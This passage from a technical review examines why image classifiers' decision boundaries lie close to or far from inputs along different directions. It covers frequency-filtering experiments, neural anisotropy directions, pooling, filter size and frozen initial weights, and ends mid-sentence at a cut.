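After each stage, the group measured the margins of low-pass test pictures. In the high-frequency bands, the boundary was close after the first stage, very far after the second, and close again after the third. They suggest that the high-frequency boundaries mainly separated low-pass pictures from high-pass ones, since adding fine detail to a low-pass picture moves it toward the high-pass set.

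The second stage is the most informative because further training on the low-pass pictures removed the old boundaries, even though the network could have kept them and fitted its new training set just as well. The paper connects this with catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of earlier skills when it trains on new data. It argues that a boundary exists only as long as training includes the features that support it.

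Weight decay could still be the cause, because the group did not repeat the experiment without it. The third stage also doesn't show that any trace of the old boundaries survived. The network may have relearned the high-pass pictures, and the group did not compare it with a new network trained for 30 passes.

### How far the causal argument goes

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out the two main rival explanations for the margins, the architecture and the training algorithm. Since only the images changed and the margins changed with them, they conclude that the margins are "necessarily caused by the information present in the data".

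The swap does rule out a fixed insensitivity to high frequencies, because a network with that insensitivity would have kept its original curve. The data are therefore one cause of the margins. But the group kept the architecture and training algorithm constant, so the experiment can't show that these have no influence. The new curve was not an exact mirror image of the original, and the accuracies on filtered pictures differed, which suggests that architecture has some influence.

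A nearest-neighbour classifier would also pass the first two tests. Its margin curve would reverse exactly after the swap, because the swap preserves all distances between pictures. If its training pictures had no high frequencies, it would be exactly invariant to them, because adding fine detail to a test picture increases the squared distance to every training picture by the same amount, so the nearest one stays nearest. Yet this classifier is not invariant to noise, as the two-pixel example showed. The swap and the low-pass experiment therefore cannot establish that neural networks are especially good at recognising useless directions.

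A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues called the link between discriminative features and small margins "only tenuously substantiated". The reviewer also asked whether the effect might come from errors in DeepFool, the search method, that vary with how discriminative a direction is. After the group replied, the reviewer raised the rating but still had some concerns about confounding factors.

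If DeepFool's search always failed at high frequencies, the swap would not have reversed the curve. The search could still overestimate the margin wherever the network responds weakly. The accuracy tests provide some independent support because they involve no search. They show that the low-pass networks usually tolerate natural fine detail, but not that they would tolerate every high-frequency perturbation.

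### Information and energy

The low-pass filter removes all the energy in a band along with the information about the label, but useless directions in real data usually contain variation unrelated to the label. In the two-pixel example, a classifier with the score x₁ + w·x₂ fits the data for any value of w if x₂ is zero at every training point. If x₂ varies randomly between −3 and 3, the classifier mislabels training points once w exceeds about a third.

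The training data put no limit on how the network responds to an empty band, so invariance to that band comes entirely from the learning algorithm. When a band is filled with irrelevant variation, the data discourage strong responses to it, apart from the accidental correlations described earlier.

Filling a frequency band with content from other pictures removes the band's information about the label but keeps its energy. In *HybridAugment++*, Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023) combined the low frequencies of one training picture with the high frequencies of another chosen at random, and kept the label of the first. They report better robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur, and equal or better accuracy on clean pictures. However, they also trained on the unaltered pictures, in which fine detail was still correlated with the label, and did not measure margins by frequency.

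*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a ResNet-18 on STL10, another photograph dataset. One training set kept the low frequencies of each picture and took the high ones from random pictures, and the other did the reverse. Both led to high training accuracy, but the network that had to rely on high frequencies generalised poorly to new pictures. The paper concludes from the training accuracy that both bands contain enough information to tell the classes apart. That is weak evidence, because a large network can memorise its training pictures, which would also explain the poor generalisation.

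Lin and colleagues separated energy from information more directly. They made two versions of CIFAR-10 with the same added high-frequency energy. One version used a different set of filters for each class, so the added detail revealed the label, and the other used the same filters for all classes. They tested each network on images from the version it was trained on, with all frequencies up to 12 cycles removed. The network trained with class-specific detail labelled 68.2% correctly, and the one trained with shared detail labelled 15.5% correctly. A network trained and tested on unmodified CIFAR-10 scored 27.2%, so extra energy alone did not make the networks use the high frequencies.

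In another experiment, each training picture combined its own high frequencies with the low frequencies of a picture from a different class, and its label matched the high frequencies. On ordinary test pictures reduced to frequencies above 12 cycles, accuracy was 64.20%, compared with 15.86% after normal training. On pictures reduced to frequencies of up to 12 cycles, it was 9.54%, compared with 81.54%. The network no longer made useful predictions from the low frequencies, although these still had most of the energy.

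Energy did affect the order of learning. Lin and colleagues tracked which frequencies the gradient of the loss emphasised during training. In this last experiment, the gradient still emphasised low frequencies at first, even though they had become misleading. In the two versions with added energy, the early gradients followed the energy of the pictures whether or not the added detail revealed the label. Energy therefore seems to determine what a network learns first, while what it eventually uses seems to depend on information. These experiments measured accuracy and gradients, so they don't show how far away the boundary was.

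### Later tests on other data and networks

Later work supports the conclusion that sensitivity to frequency depends on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures with frequencies randomly deleted and tested them on complete pictures. Deleting 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

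*Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) extends the question to networks that outline objects in medical images. In all three architectures, removing high frequencies from the network's internal signals harmed segmentation severely on one dataset and much less on another. The most sensitive layers depended on both the architecture and the dataset. Each network was trained only once, so the study can't show how much these results depend on the random start.

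Training methods also affect which frequencies a network relies on, even when the original pictures are the same. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compares networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. Newer training recipes mostly improved accuracy on pictures with only high frequencies and changed it little on pictures with only low ones. Some data augmentations made networks rely unusually strongly on high frequencies.

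Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, came closest to an independent replication of the filtering experiments. They started from a linear model with a penalty of strength λ on its squared weights. If the coefficients of different waves are uncorrelated, the weight on a wave is

v = τ/(τ + λ) · v₀

Here τ is the variance of that wave's coefficient across the training pictures, and v₀ is the weight the model would have without the penalty. The wave's information about the label affects v₀, and its energy affects the fraction in front. With λ = 1, a wave with variance 10 keeps 91% of its weight and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. The weight on an empty band is zero. Their theory for deeper linear convolutional networks suggests that sensitivity should follow the energy of the pictures more closely as depth and weight decay increase.

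They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, using ordinary pictures and pictures without low frequencies. For each wave, they measured the average slope of the network's output. As predicted, sensitivity mostly followed the frequency content of the training pictures, and followed it more closely with stronger weight decay. The effect of depth was clear in simple convolutional networks but less consistent in others. The predictions could fail in networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

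Contrary to the theory's prediction, networks trained without low frequencies remained sensitive to the very lowest ones. They were generally less sensitive to these frequencies than networks trained on ordinary pictures, but the difference was not always statistically significant. The high-pass MNIST experiment of 2020 gave a similar result. Removing the low frequencies increased the margins at those frequencies, but the published plot suggests that they stayed below 10, compared with about 50 at high frequencies for a network trained on ordinary MNIST. The filtered digits are also fainter, which may account for part of the gap.

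Godfrey and colleagues think small filters, pooling and the nonlinear operations between layers are more likely causes of the remaining sensitivity than the random starting weights. In many cases, training increased the slopes at the lowest frequencies, so they were not simply left over from those weights.

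## How architecture favours some input directions

The filtering experiments varied the pictures but not the architecture. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of architecture. They trained several networks on the same simple task many times, changing only the direction in input space that carried the label.

### The same task in different directions

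Each input was a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale picture, a point in 1,024 dimensions, with a label y of +1 or −1. The group generated it as x = ε·y·v + w, where v is a direction of length 1 and w is Gaussian noise perpendicular to v. In the main experiment, ε was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 3. The component along v is therefore always 1 or −1, and a flat boundary perpendicular to v labels every input correctly. But a typical noise vector has a length of 3·√1,023, or about 96, so the component along v is only about a hundredth of the input's length.

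The group set the direction v to one wave of the Fourier transform, trained each network on 10,000 inputs, tested it on 10,000 new ones, and then started again with the next wave. A learner with no preference among directions would reach the same test accuracy for every wave.

VGG, ResNet and DenseNet reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training inputs for every wave, but they labelled new inputs well only for some waves. LeNet did not always fit even the training set. Logistic regression generalised perfectly for every wave at every noise level tested.

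A network that fits the training inputs but fails on new ones must have memorised accidental patterns in the noise. It responds to directions that carry no information about the label and only weakly to the one direction that does. This is the opposite of a bias toward invariance to non-discriminative directions.

Logistic regression has an unfair advantage here because it cannot memorise this much noise. A linear classifier with 1,024 weights can fit arbitrary labels on only about 2,000 points, so it has to use v to fit 10,000. But a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons also generalised perfectly, even though its roughly one million weights let it memorise far more. Capacity alone therefore can't explain why the convolutional networks failed.

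When the group replaced the waves with random perpendicular directions, accuracy was about the same for most of them. Each random direction mixes favoured and disfavoured waves, which hides the differences in accuracy, just as random subspaces hide differences between margins.

### How pooling creates a preference

Pooling layers shrink a picture by merging neighbouring values, for example by replacing each pair with its average. This can favour some waves over others. When the group removed all the pooling layers, accuracy became similar for all waves, even though the networks then had more capacity.

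Pooling can destroy information. Suppose a picture is a row of four pixels, and pooling averages the first two and the last two separately. The table shows what this does to four wave patterns.

| Pattern before pooling | After pooling |
|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) | (½, −½) |
| Shifted slow wave (0, 1, 0, −1) | (½, −½) |
| Alternating (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0) |

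The alternating pattern disappears, and the two slow waves become identical, an effect called aliasing, so only their sum remains. If the label has size 1 in the first slow wave and the second contains noise with a standard deviation of 3, the best possible classifier labels 63% of inputs correctly. It would score 100% if the label were in the uniform pattern and 50% if it were in the alternating one.

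A convolutional layer placed before the pooling layer could prevent the aliasing by filtering out the noisy wave first. To analyse this case, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a simplified network that treats its input x as a list of wave strengths:

f(x) = θᵀA(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x)

Here ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The adjustable list φ stands for the convolutional layers, and the fixed list m gives how strongly the averaging step passes each wave. The matrix A merges waves as pooling does, and θ contains the weights of the final layer. If m is not zero for the useful wave, φ can amplify that wave and set all the others to zero. The best achievable accuracy is therefore the same for every wave whose entry in m is not zero.

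Training may still fail to find this solution, because the curvature of the loss differs between waves. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as a weight changes. At random starting weights, the average curvature for the weight φᵢ is proportional to mᵢ², so it is larger for waves that pooling passes more strongly. Gradient descent overshoots in the most curved direction unless its steps are small enough. If pooling passes one wave at full strength and another at a tenth, the second wave's weight has a hundredth of the curvature and needs on the order of a hundred times as many steps. Meanwhile, a large network can fit the training inputs using noise in the other waves.

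The group compared the curvature due to the useful wave with the largest curvature due to noise:

ζ = ε²m(ℓ)² / (σ² · max m²)

Here ℓ is the useful wave and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They expect fast training when ζ is much greater than 1. With ε = 1 and σ = 3, ζ is only 1/9 for a wave that pooling passes at full strength and 1/900 for one that pooling reduces to a tenth of its strength. In their experiments, real networks also took much longer to fit some waves than others, even with little noise.

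### Finding the directions before training

Neural anisotropy directions (NADs) are perpendicular input directions ranked by how readily an architecture separates data along them. Fourier waves are only a guess at what these directions are, and testing every direction by training would take far too long. The group instead estimated them from untrained networks:

1. Draw random starting weights for the architecture.
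2. Compute the gradient of the network's score with respect to the input at a chosen point.
3. Repeat with many new sets of weights and average the outer products of the gradients. Call the result G.
4. Take the eigenvectors of G, starting with the largest eigenvalue.

G resembles the average gradient outer product, which averages over inputs for one trained network, but G averages over random weights before training.

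The average squared slope along a direction v is vᵀGv. If it is 0.01, at most 1% of the random networks have a squared slope of 1 or more along v, so networks that separate data along v are rare before training. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a direction with a large eigenvalue is easy to learn. The group therefore also calculated how strongly changing the weights alters the slope along each direction. This gave very similar directions but was less numerically stable.

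For the simplified pooling network, the slope along wave i is (Aᵀθ)ᵢ·φᵢ·mᵢ. The entries of φ are random, independent and zero on average, so the product of the slopes along two different waves averages to zero. The average squared slope along wave i is proportional to mᵢ². G is therefore diagonal, and its eigenvectors are the individual waves, ranked by how strongly pooling passes them. In the four-pixel example, m² is 1 for the uniform pattern, ½ for the slow waves and 0 for the alternating pattern. The curvature of the loss gives the same ranking.

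G is a multiple of the identity matrix for logistic regression and for a fully connected network with one hidden layer. All its eigenvalues are equal, so neither architecture favours any input direction.

The NADs of real convolutional networks are less simple. Each ResNet-18 NAD combines many separate frequencies, and those of DenseNet-121 do not progress steadily from coarse to fine. When the group repeated the synthetic task with v set to each NAD in turn, test accuracy fell steadily from the first directions to the last. It fell earliest and furthest for the networks whose eigenvalues shrink fastest, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best on photographs.

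Exact gradients did not give useful results, so the group estimated each slope by moving the input 100 units in both directions. NADs therefore describe how a random network responds to large changes in its input, which complicates their interpretation. The group left open why large steps work better than exact gradients.

### Planted features and reversed pictures

To test whether NADs matter for photographs, the group added an artificial clue to every CIFAR-10 training picture by replacing its content along selected NADs with +0.05 or −0.05, depending on the class. Each direction can mark two classes, one for each sign, so ten classes need five directions. Two neighbouring NADs in three colour channels provide six. A classifier could then label the training set perfectly from the clue alone, but the unaltered test pictures did not contain it.

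A ResNet-18 trained with the clue in the first NADs had very low test accuracy. When the clue was in the last NADs, the network generalised almost as if the clue weren't there. The group proposes that training settles on the earliest directions that can separate the classes, then ignores useful features in later ones.

High test accuracy shows that the network learned the real features, but low accuracy is harder to interpret. Training had reduced the content along the first NADs to a reliable ±0.05. If photographs vary strongly along these directions, their natural content there could override everything else the network has learned. Removing that content from the test pictures would show whether the network had failed to learn the real features or had given them too little weight.

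In the second experiment, the group wrote each picture as a combination of NADs and reversed the order of the coefficients. Like the frequency swap, this loses no information and preserves all distances between pictures. The networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was far lower than on ordinary CIFAR-10. The frequency swap had lowered the test accuracy of the same kinds of networks on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points or less.

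The reversal shows that these networks depend on how the information is arranged, but it does not prove that the NAD ranking is the reason. A random rotation would also destroy the local patterns that convolutional filters detect, and the group did not report one as a control.

### Small filters and high frequencies

The size of the convolutional filters may matter too. In the preprint *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020), Caro, Ju and colleagues proposed that small filters make networks favour high-frequency features, and that this is one reason adversarial perturbations often contain fine patterns.

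In 2018, Gunasekar and colleagues proved a theorem about networks without nonlinear operations. If the layers are fully connected, gradient descent tends toward the solution whose overall input-to-output weights have the smallest sum of squares. If the layers are convolutional, with filters as wide as the image, it tends toward solutions that use few frequencies, and this tendency is stronger in deeper networks. The theorem does not determine whether those frequencies are high or low.

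Caro and colleagues add that a filter confined to a few pixels cannot select a narrow range of frequencies. The three-pixel filter (¼, ½, ¼), for example, blocks the finest wave but still passes half the strength of a wave with half that frequency. A wider filter can separate the two much more sharply. This argument explains why small filters respond to a broad range of frequencies, but not why they would respond more strongly to high ones. The preprint's summary of its proof also relies on an upper limit on the energy of the network's overall weights, and an upper limit alone cannot show that their high-frequency energy increases.

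The preprint's experiments are more convincing. Linear networks were trained and tested on CIFAR-10 pictures that contained a class-specific signal in one frequency range. Such networks labelled about 41% of the pictures correctly without the signal, but all of them reached almost 100% with a low-frequency signal. The table gives the accuracy for medium- and high-frequency signals.

| Linear network | Hidden layers | Medium frequency | High frequency |
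|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 | 41.45% | 41.38% |
| Fully connected | 3 | 46.37% | 41.21% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 1 | 41.03% | 41.38% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 3 | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Convolutional, small filters | 1 | 49.99% | 53.60% |
| Convolutional, small filters | 3 | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Small filters, not shared | 1 | 44.39% | 46.23% |
| Small filters, not shared | 3 | 47.36% | 54.73% |

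A fully connected linear network can represent every linear function, including those the small-filter networks found. The architecture must therefore have changed which solution training reached, which is what inductive bias means. The last two rows come from networks that learn a different small filter at each position. These networks gained much less from the signal, so small filters have most of their effect when the network applies the same filter everywhere. Small filters also helped greatly at medium frequencies, so the results fit a broad response across frequencies at least as well as a preference for the finest patterns.

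*Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the published version, extends the comparison to nonlinear networks and more datasets. As the filters grew from 3 pixels wide to the full 32, the share of high-frequency energy in the network's overall weights fell, and filter size had a stronger effect in deeper networks. In the abstract, Caro and colleagues describe the effect as independent of the training dataset, but MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, gave different results. They attribute this to a lack of useful fine detail. The high-pass MNIST experiment of 2020 contradicts that explanation, because fine detail alone was enough to classify the digits.

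In one preprint, adversarial perturbations on ImageNet contained finer patterns for purely convolutional networks than for vision transformers, with hybrids in between. Perturbations were coarser for transformers that divide the image into larger patches. The networks were pretrained, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Avoiding small filters changed the frequencies of the perturbations but did not make networks much less vulnerable overall.

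### A cost of shift invariance

Applying the same filter everywhere helps a network give the same answer when an object moves. This invariance can bring the decision boundary closer to the inputs. Suppose each of two classes contains one grey 32 by 32 picture, with a white dot in the first and a black dot in the same place in the second. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1. A linear classifier that uses only the dot's pixel has a margin of 1 on both pictures.

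A linear classifier that must also give the same score when the picture shifts, with pixels leaving one edge and re-entering at the other, has to weight all 1,024 pixels equally. By the margin formula, its margin is 1/√1,024, or 1/32, so its boundary is 32 times closer than without this requirement. The classifier is invariant to every change that preserves overall brightness, but an attacker can change the label by making the whole picture very slightly darker or brighter.

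Shift invariance does not always reduce the margin this much. A nonlinear classifier can add the largest and smallest pixel values, which gives 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one wherever the dot is. Its margin is about 0.71, because the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary lowers the white pixel by ½ and one grey pixel by ½. The reduction depends on which shift-invariant function the network learns.

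### How data and architecture combine

If architecture favours certain directions, one has to explain why the margin curves changed so much when only the pictures changed. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, provide a possible answer. They studied how the matrix G, the average outer product of input gradients over random weights, changes when training begins. Their conjecture is that the change is proportional to

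G S G

where S is the sum of the outer products of the training inputs with themselves. Along each direction, S measures how much energy the data have. They proved versions of this for two simple kinds of very wide networks.

Suppose G is 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, with no mixing between them, and the data have energy 1 along the first and 4 along the second. The product is 1·1·1 = 1 for the first and 0.01·4·0.01 = 0.0004 for the second. The network's sensitivity changes 2,500 times as much along the first direction, although the data have four times as much energy along the second. In a fully connected network, where G is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, the early changes are roughly proportional to the data's energy along each direction.

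In the frequency swap, moving the energy to high frequencies changes S but not G, so the network's sensitivity should largely follow the energy, though not as an exact mirror image. The measured curves matched this prediction. The formula does not involve the labels, which agrees with the finding by Lin and colleagues that energy influences what a network learns first. This also means the formula cannot explain how a network later comes to rely on the features that predict the label.

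Movahedi and colleagues conjecture that the starting preference persists through training. They gave CIFAR-10 images artificial labels that depended on each image's position along one chosen direction. LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer all reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy was lower when the chosen direction had a smaller GSG eigenvalue. The effect extends to a transformer and to curved boundaries, though the researchers removed the networks' usual normalisation layers.

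The researchers also tested networks that could use either a simple linear feature or a more complicated nonlinear one. The networks used the linear feature when both lay in favoured directions. As the researchers moved the linear feature to less favoured directions, the networks relied increasingly on the nonlinear one.

The effect of G was small on natural labels. When Movahedi and colleagues discarded the half of the CIFAR-10 training images least aligned with G, ResNet-18 reached 73.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% after discarding half at random.

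More data can also overcome the preference. In the synthetic task of 2020, a ResNet-18 with enough training inputs generalised perfectly even when the label lay in a disfavoured direction. Architecture therefore matters most when several features fit the training data or when examples are scarce. The boundary depends on both architecture and data, because the starting weights contain no information about the labels, and the same data can lead one architecture to use a direction that another ignores. This contradicts the claim in *Hold me tight!* that the data alone determine the boundary. The NAD experiments measured accuracy rather than distance to the boundary, so measuring subspace margins along the NADs of trained networks would give a more direct comparison.

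### The opposite ranking in generative models

In some kinds of network, a large eigenvalue does not mark an easy direction. In *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2025) applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Such a model outputs a correction for every pixel, so they averaged the outer products of these outputs, rather than of input gradients, over random weights. They then trained models on datasets that each varied along a single eigenvector.

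Both a convolutional model and a diffusion transformer (DiT) reproduced the data best along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. A classifier's score must change along a useful direction, whereas a diffusion model's output points toward likely pictures and so should be weak along directions in which the data vary freely. Floros and colleagues also showed for a linear model that random fluctuations in training are larger along directions with large eigenvalues. They caution that their results are not directly comparable with those for classifiers.

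The transformer had a less detailed ranking of input directions than the convolutional model. Floros and colleagues proved that, under common assumptions about the starting weights, there are at most as many different eigenvalues as patches. A 16 by 16 picture divided into 4 by 4 pixel patches has 16 patches, so its 256 directions share at most 16 eigenvalues, and many directions tie in the ranking. They interpret this as a weaker inductive bias than convolutional networks have, though they tested only small models.

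## What gradient descent does with directions the data do not use

A neural network's random initial weights make it respond to almost every direction in input space. For the network to become invariant to directions that carry no information about the label, training has to remove its initial response to them or make it negligible. The effect of gradient descent depends on whether the direction is noisy or empty. A direction is noisy if the training inputs vary along it in a way unrelated to the label, like the second pixel in the two-pixel example. It is empty if the inputs do not vary along it at all, like the fine patterns in the low-pass copy of CIFAR-10.

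A network can become more invariant to a direction full of noise than to an empty one, along which the training data do not vary. If the network responds to the noise, some training points come closer to being mislabelled. These points dominate the gradient of the loss, so gradient descent weakens the response. A response to an empty direction does not bring any training point closer to being mislabelled, so gradient descent does not weaken it in this way.

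### Why the starting weights survive

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a network with one hidden layer:

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0)

Here wᵢ lists the weights from the input to neuron i, and uᵢ is the weight from that neuron to the output. For a training example x with label y, the gradient of the loss L with respect to wᵢ is

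L′(y·N(x)) · y · uᵢ · x

if the neuron is active (wᵢ·x is above zero), and zero otherwise. Everything in front of x is a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of the training input. Each update is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, and so is the total change after any number of steps. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace P, the change also lies in P. The part of wᵢ at right angles to P keeps its random starting value exactly.

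The same is true of the first layer of a deeper fully connected network, because the later layers affect only the number that multiplies x. The weight of a pixel with the same non-zero value in every picture does receive updates, but it acts like a constant added to the neuron's input.

Suppose a linear classifier has the starting weights (0.2, 0.5) and its training points are (1, 0) for "plus" and (−1, 0) for "minus". Training raises the first weight, say to 4, and leaves the second at 0.5. At the point (1, 0) the score is 4, so the boundary is 1 unit away horizontally and 8 units away vertically. If both weights had started at zero, the vertical distance would be infinite.

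In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the least-squares solution with the smallest weights. *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations* (Rocks and Mehta, 2021) analyses this solution. The solution's predictions depend only on the part of a new input that lies in the space spanned by the training inputs, so they are exactly invariant to every direction orthogonal to that space. When there are fewer training points than dimensions, some of those directions may be useful for prediction, and the invariance then causes error.

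Rocks and Mehta show that putting a fixed layer of random weights before the regression makes the projection oblique, so a perturbation at right angles to all the training data can then change the prediction. Neural networks can't avoid random weights by starting from zero, because neurons with identical weights would receive identical updates and never learn different features.

### How close the boundary comes

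Melamed and colleagues used the frozen weights to prove two theorems. They assumed that the data lie exactly in a linear subspace and do not use ℓ of the d input dimensions. The m neurons have Gaussian initial weights with variance 1/d, and the output weights are 1/√m or −1/√m. Gradient descent, with or without random batches, trains only the first layer on the logistic loss.

Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the slope of the score in the empty directions. At an input where k neurons are active, this slope is the length of a sum of k frozen weight vectors, each multiplied by 1/√m or −1/√m. Each vector has ℓ random components with variance 1/d, so the squared length of the sum is about kℓ/(md). The theorem guarantees that the squared length is at least half this value with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the neurons are active and three quarters of the dimensions are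 empty, as in the low-pass CIFAR-10 pictures, the slope is typically about 0.61. By a straight-line estimate, the boundary is then about 1.6 units from an input with a score of 1.

A slope at one point does not prove that the boundary is close, because neurons can switch on or off along the way. The second theorem therefore constructs a perturbation that changes the label. It adds up the frozen parts of the weights, with a plus sign for neurons that lower the score and a minus sign for neurons that raise it. Moving along this direction activates the first group more strongly and the second group less strongly. The direction is the same for every input in the data subspace, apart from its sign, and only the required length differs. With high probability, this length is at most

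8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the score.

This theorem's conditions are very restrictive for networks of practical size. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation of their proof. With 2,304 empty dimensions out of 3,072, as in the low-pass experiment, it covers networks with at most seven hidden neurons. The guaranteed length is also large. If a quarter of the neurons count toward k′, it is about 52 times the score, while the longest possible CIFAR-10 picture with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a length of about 55. The theorem becomes informative only for inputs with many more dimensions, where the length of a picture grows faster than the score. The theorem about the slope has no such restriction on the number of neurons.

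Real images also do not lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 do in MNIST. The data still vary slightly along the remaining directions, so gradient descent does change the weights along them, but slowly.

### Smaller starting weights and weight penalties

Shrinking the starting weights reduces the leftover response proportionally. Melamed and colleagues prove that if the starting variance is 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d, the slope in the empty directions is at most 1/√d. When each input coordinate is of order 1, the corresponding perturbation is about as long as the input.

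The other remedy is a penalty on the squared weights. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each step multiplies the leftover by 1 − ηλ, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ remains after T steps. The training examples don't affect this part of the weights, so nothing counteracts the shrinking. In this setting, a weight penalty affects the empty directions in the same way as smaller starting weights.

Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on networks that their proofs do not cover. In one test, they placed seven training points along a diagonal line in the plane and trained every layer of a network with 100 hidden neurons. With the default starting weights, the boundary passed close to the line of data. When they divided the starting weights by three or added a penalty, the boundary moved much further away in the perpendicular direction. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

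They also reduced MNIST to 32 dimensions, leaving 752 of its 784 dimensions empty, and trained a three-layer network on it. When the first layer started with smaller weights, attacks needed larger perturbations to succeed, both in the empty directions and when unrestricted. Attacks within the 32 dimensions that contained the data were hardly affected. The starting weights left in the empty directions therefore made the network more vulnerable, although it didn't need them for its predictions on the data.

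### Whether longer training removes the leftover

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this vulnerability comes from stopping training too early. Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by increasing its weights. The weights along directions the data use grow without limit while those along unused directions stay constant, so the unused directions' share of the total shrinks to zero.

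The objection is correct about the limit, but the useful weights grow slowly. In the linear example, the gradient on the first weight, w₁, is about e^(−w₁), so w₁ grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling w₁ from 4 to 8 doubles the vertical margin from 8 to 16, but takes about 50 times as many steps. The leftover can therefore still matter after a training run of ordinary length.

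Haldar and colleagues propose another cause that does not depend on the starting weights. In their model, the data form clusters whose useful signal has d dimensions within an input space of D dimensions, and each cluster has its own random offset in the full space. They prove that a converged two-layer network classifies new points correctly, but that a perturbation outside the signal subspace can change its labels. The largest change this perturbation makes to any single coordinate shrinks toward zero as D − d grows.

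However, all points in a cluster share the same offset and label, so the offsets carry information about the label. The perturbation in the proof runs along the sum of the offsets, each multiplied by its cluster's label. This direction helps separate the classes, even though Haldar and colleagues treat it as outside the signal. Their theorem therefore describes sensitivity to an unintended clue rather than a failure to ignore useless directions. In their simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly, which makes sense if the network learned the sensitivity from the offsets.

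Their MNIST experiment fits the leftover explanation better. They trained a convolutional network on digits with a uniform grey border added. As the border widened, the perturbation needed to lower accuracy to a given level got shorter, until its length levelled off. The border was the same in every picture, so it contained no offset that could reveal the label.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet pictures at three resolutions. Increasing the width from 64 to 320 pixels raised the number of input values from 12,288 to 307,200, but one estimate of the number of dimensions in which the pictures actually vary rose only from about 21 to 23. All the networks were about 99% accurate, but those trained at higher resolutions were more vulnerable to attacks that limited how much each pixel could change. This fits both explanations, since a larger picture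 has more nearly empty directions and more room for unintended clues.

### The empty bands of CIFAR-10

In the low-pass experiment of 2020, the margins in the empty high-frequency bands became very large, which seems inconsistent with the weights staying frozen. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attributed the large margins to the inductive bias of training, but gradient descent on the training examples alone would have left a fully connected first layer as sensitive to those bands as it was at the start.

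Weight decay could account for the difference. The training run used a weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and about 19,500 steps. If the first layer were fully connected and the step size averaged 0.1, each step without momentum would multiply the leftover by 1 − 0.1 × 0.0005, or 0.99995, and about 38% of its starting value would remain after 19,500 steps. Momentum carries each update into later steps, multiplied by 0.9 each time, which makes the update's total effect ten times as large. With momentum, about 0.006% would remain.

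This calculation is only an illustration, because the networks in the experiment were convolutional. A small filter has too few weights to respond independently to every frequency. For example, training on a uniform picture changes each weight of a three-weight filter by the same amount, g. This changes the filter's response to uniform pictures by 3g and its response to the finest alternating pattern by g, up to sign. Training on coarse patterns therefore affects the response to fine ones, even if the training pictures contain no fine patterns. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, add a further complication, because the effect of the leftover then depends on its size relative to the other weights.

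The experiment suggests that weight decay was not the only cause. A DenseNet-121 trained on full pictures also became nearly invariant to the empty bands after a few passes through the filtered pictures at a low learning rate. At a step size of 0.001, for instance, weight decay would leave about 98% of a frozen component after ten passes in batches of 128, even with momentum. Something else must have reduced the response, plausibly the shared filters, though changes in the later layers could also have done so.

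Godfrey and colleagues provide more direct evidence that weight decay matters in convolutional networks. They found that sensitivity followed the frequency content of the training pictures more closely when weight decay was stronger. Repeating the low-pass experiment without weight decay and with several sizes of starting weights could help separate the causes. If the margins in the empty bands stayed large in every run, the explanation would have to be the architecture or gradient descent itself.

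### Margin maximisation in noisy directions

When a direction contains noise, the training examples do affect the weights along it. The main theory of where this leads is margin maximisation. Haldar and colleagues state a 2020 theorem by Lyu and Li for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Suppose gradient descent trains such a network on the logistic loss until it labels every example correctly, with the average loss below 1/n for n examples. Under some regularity conditions, the relative sizes of its weights then approach a solution of this problem:

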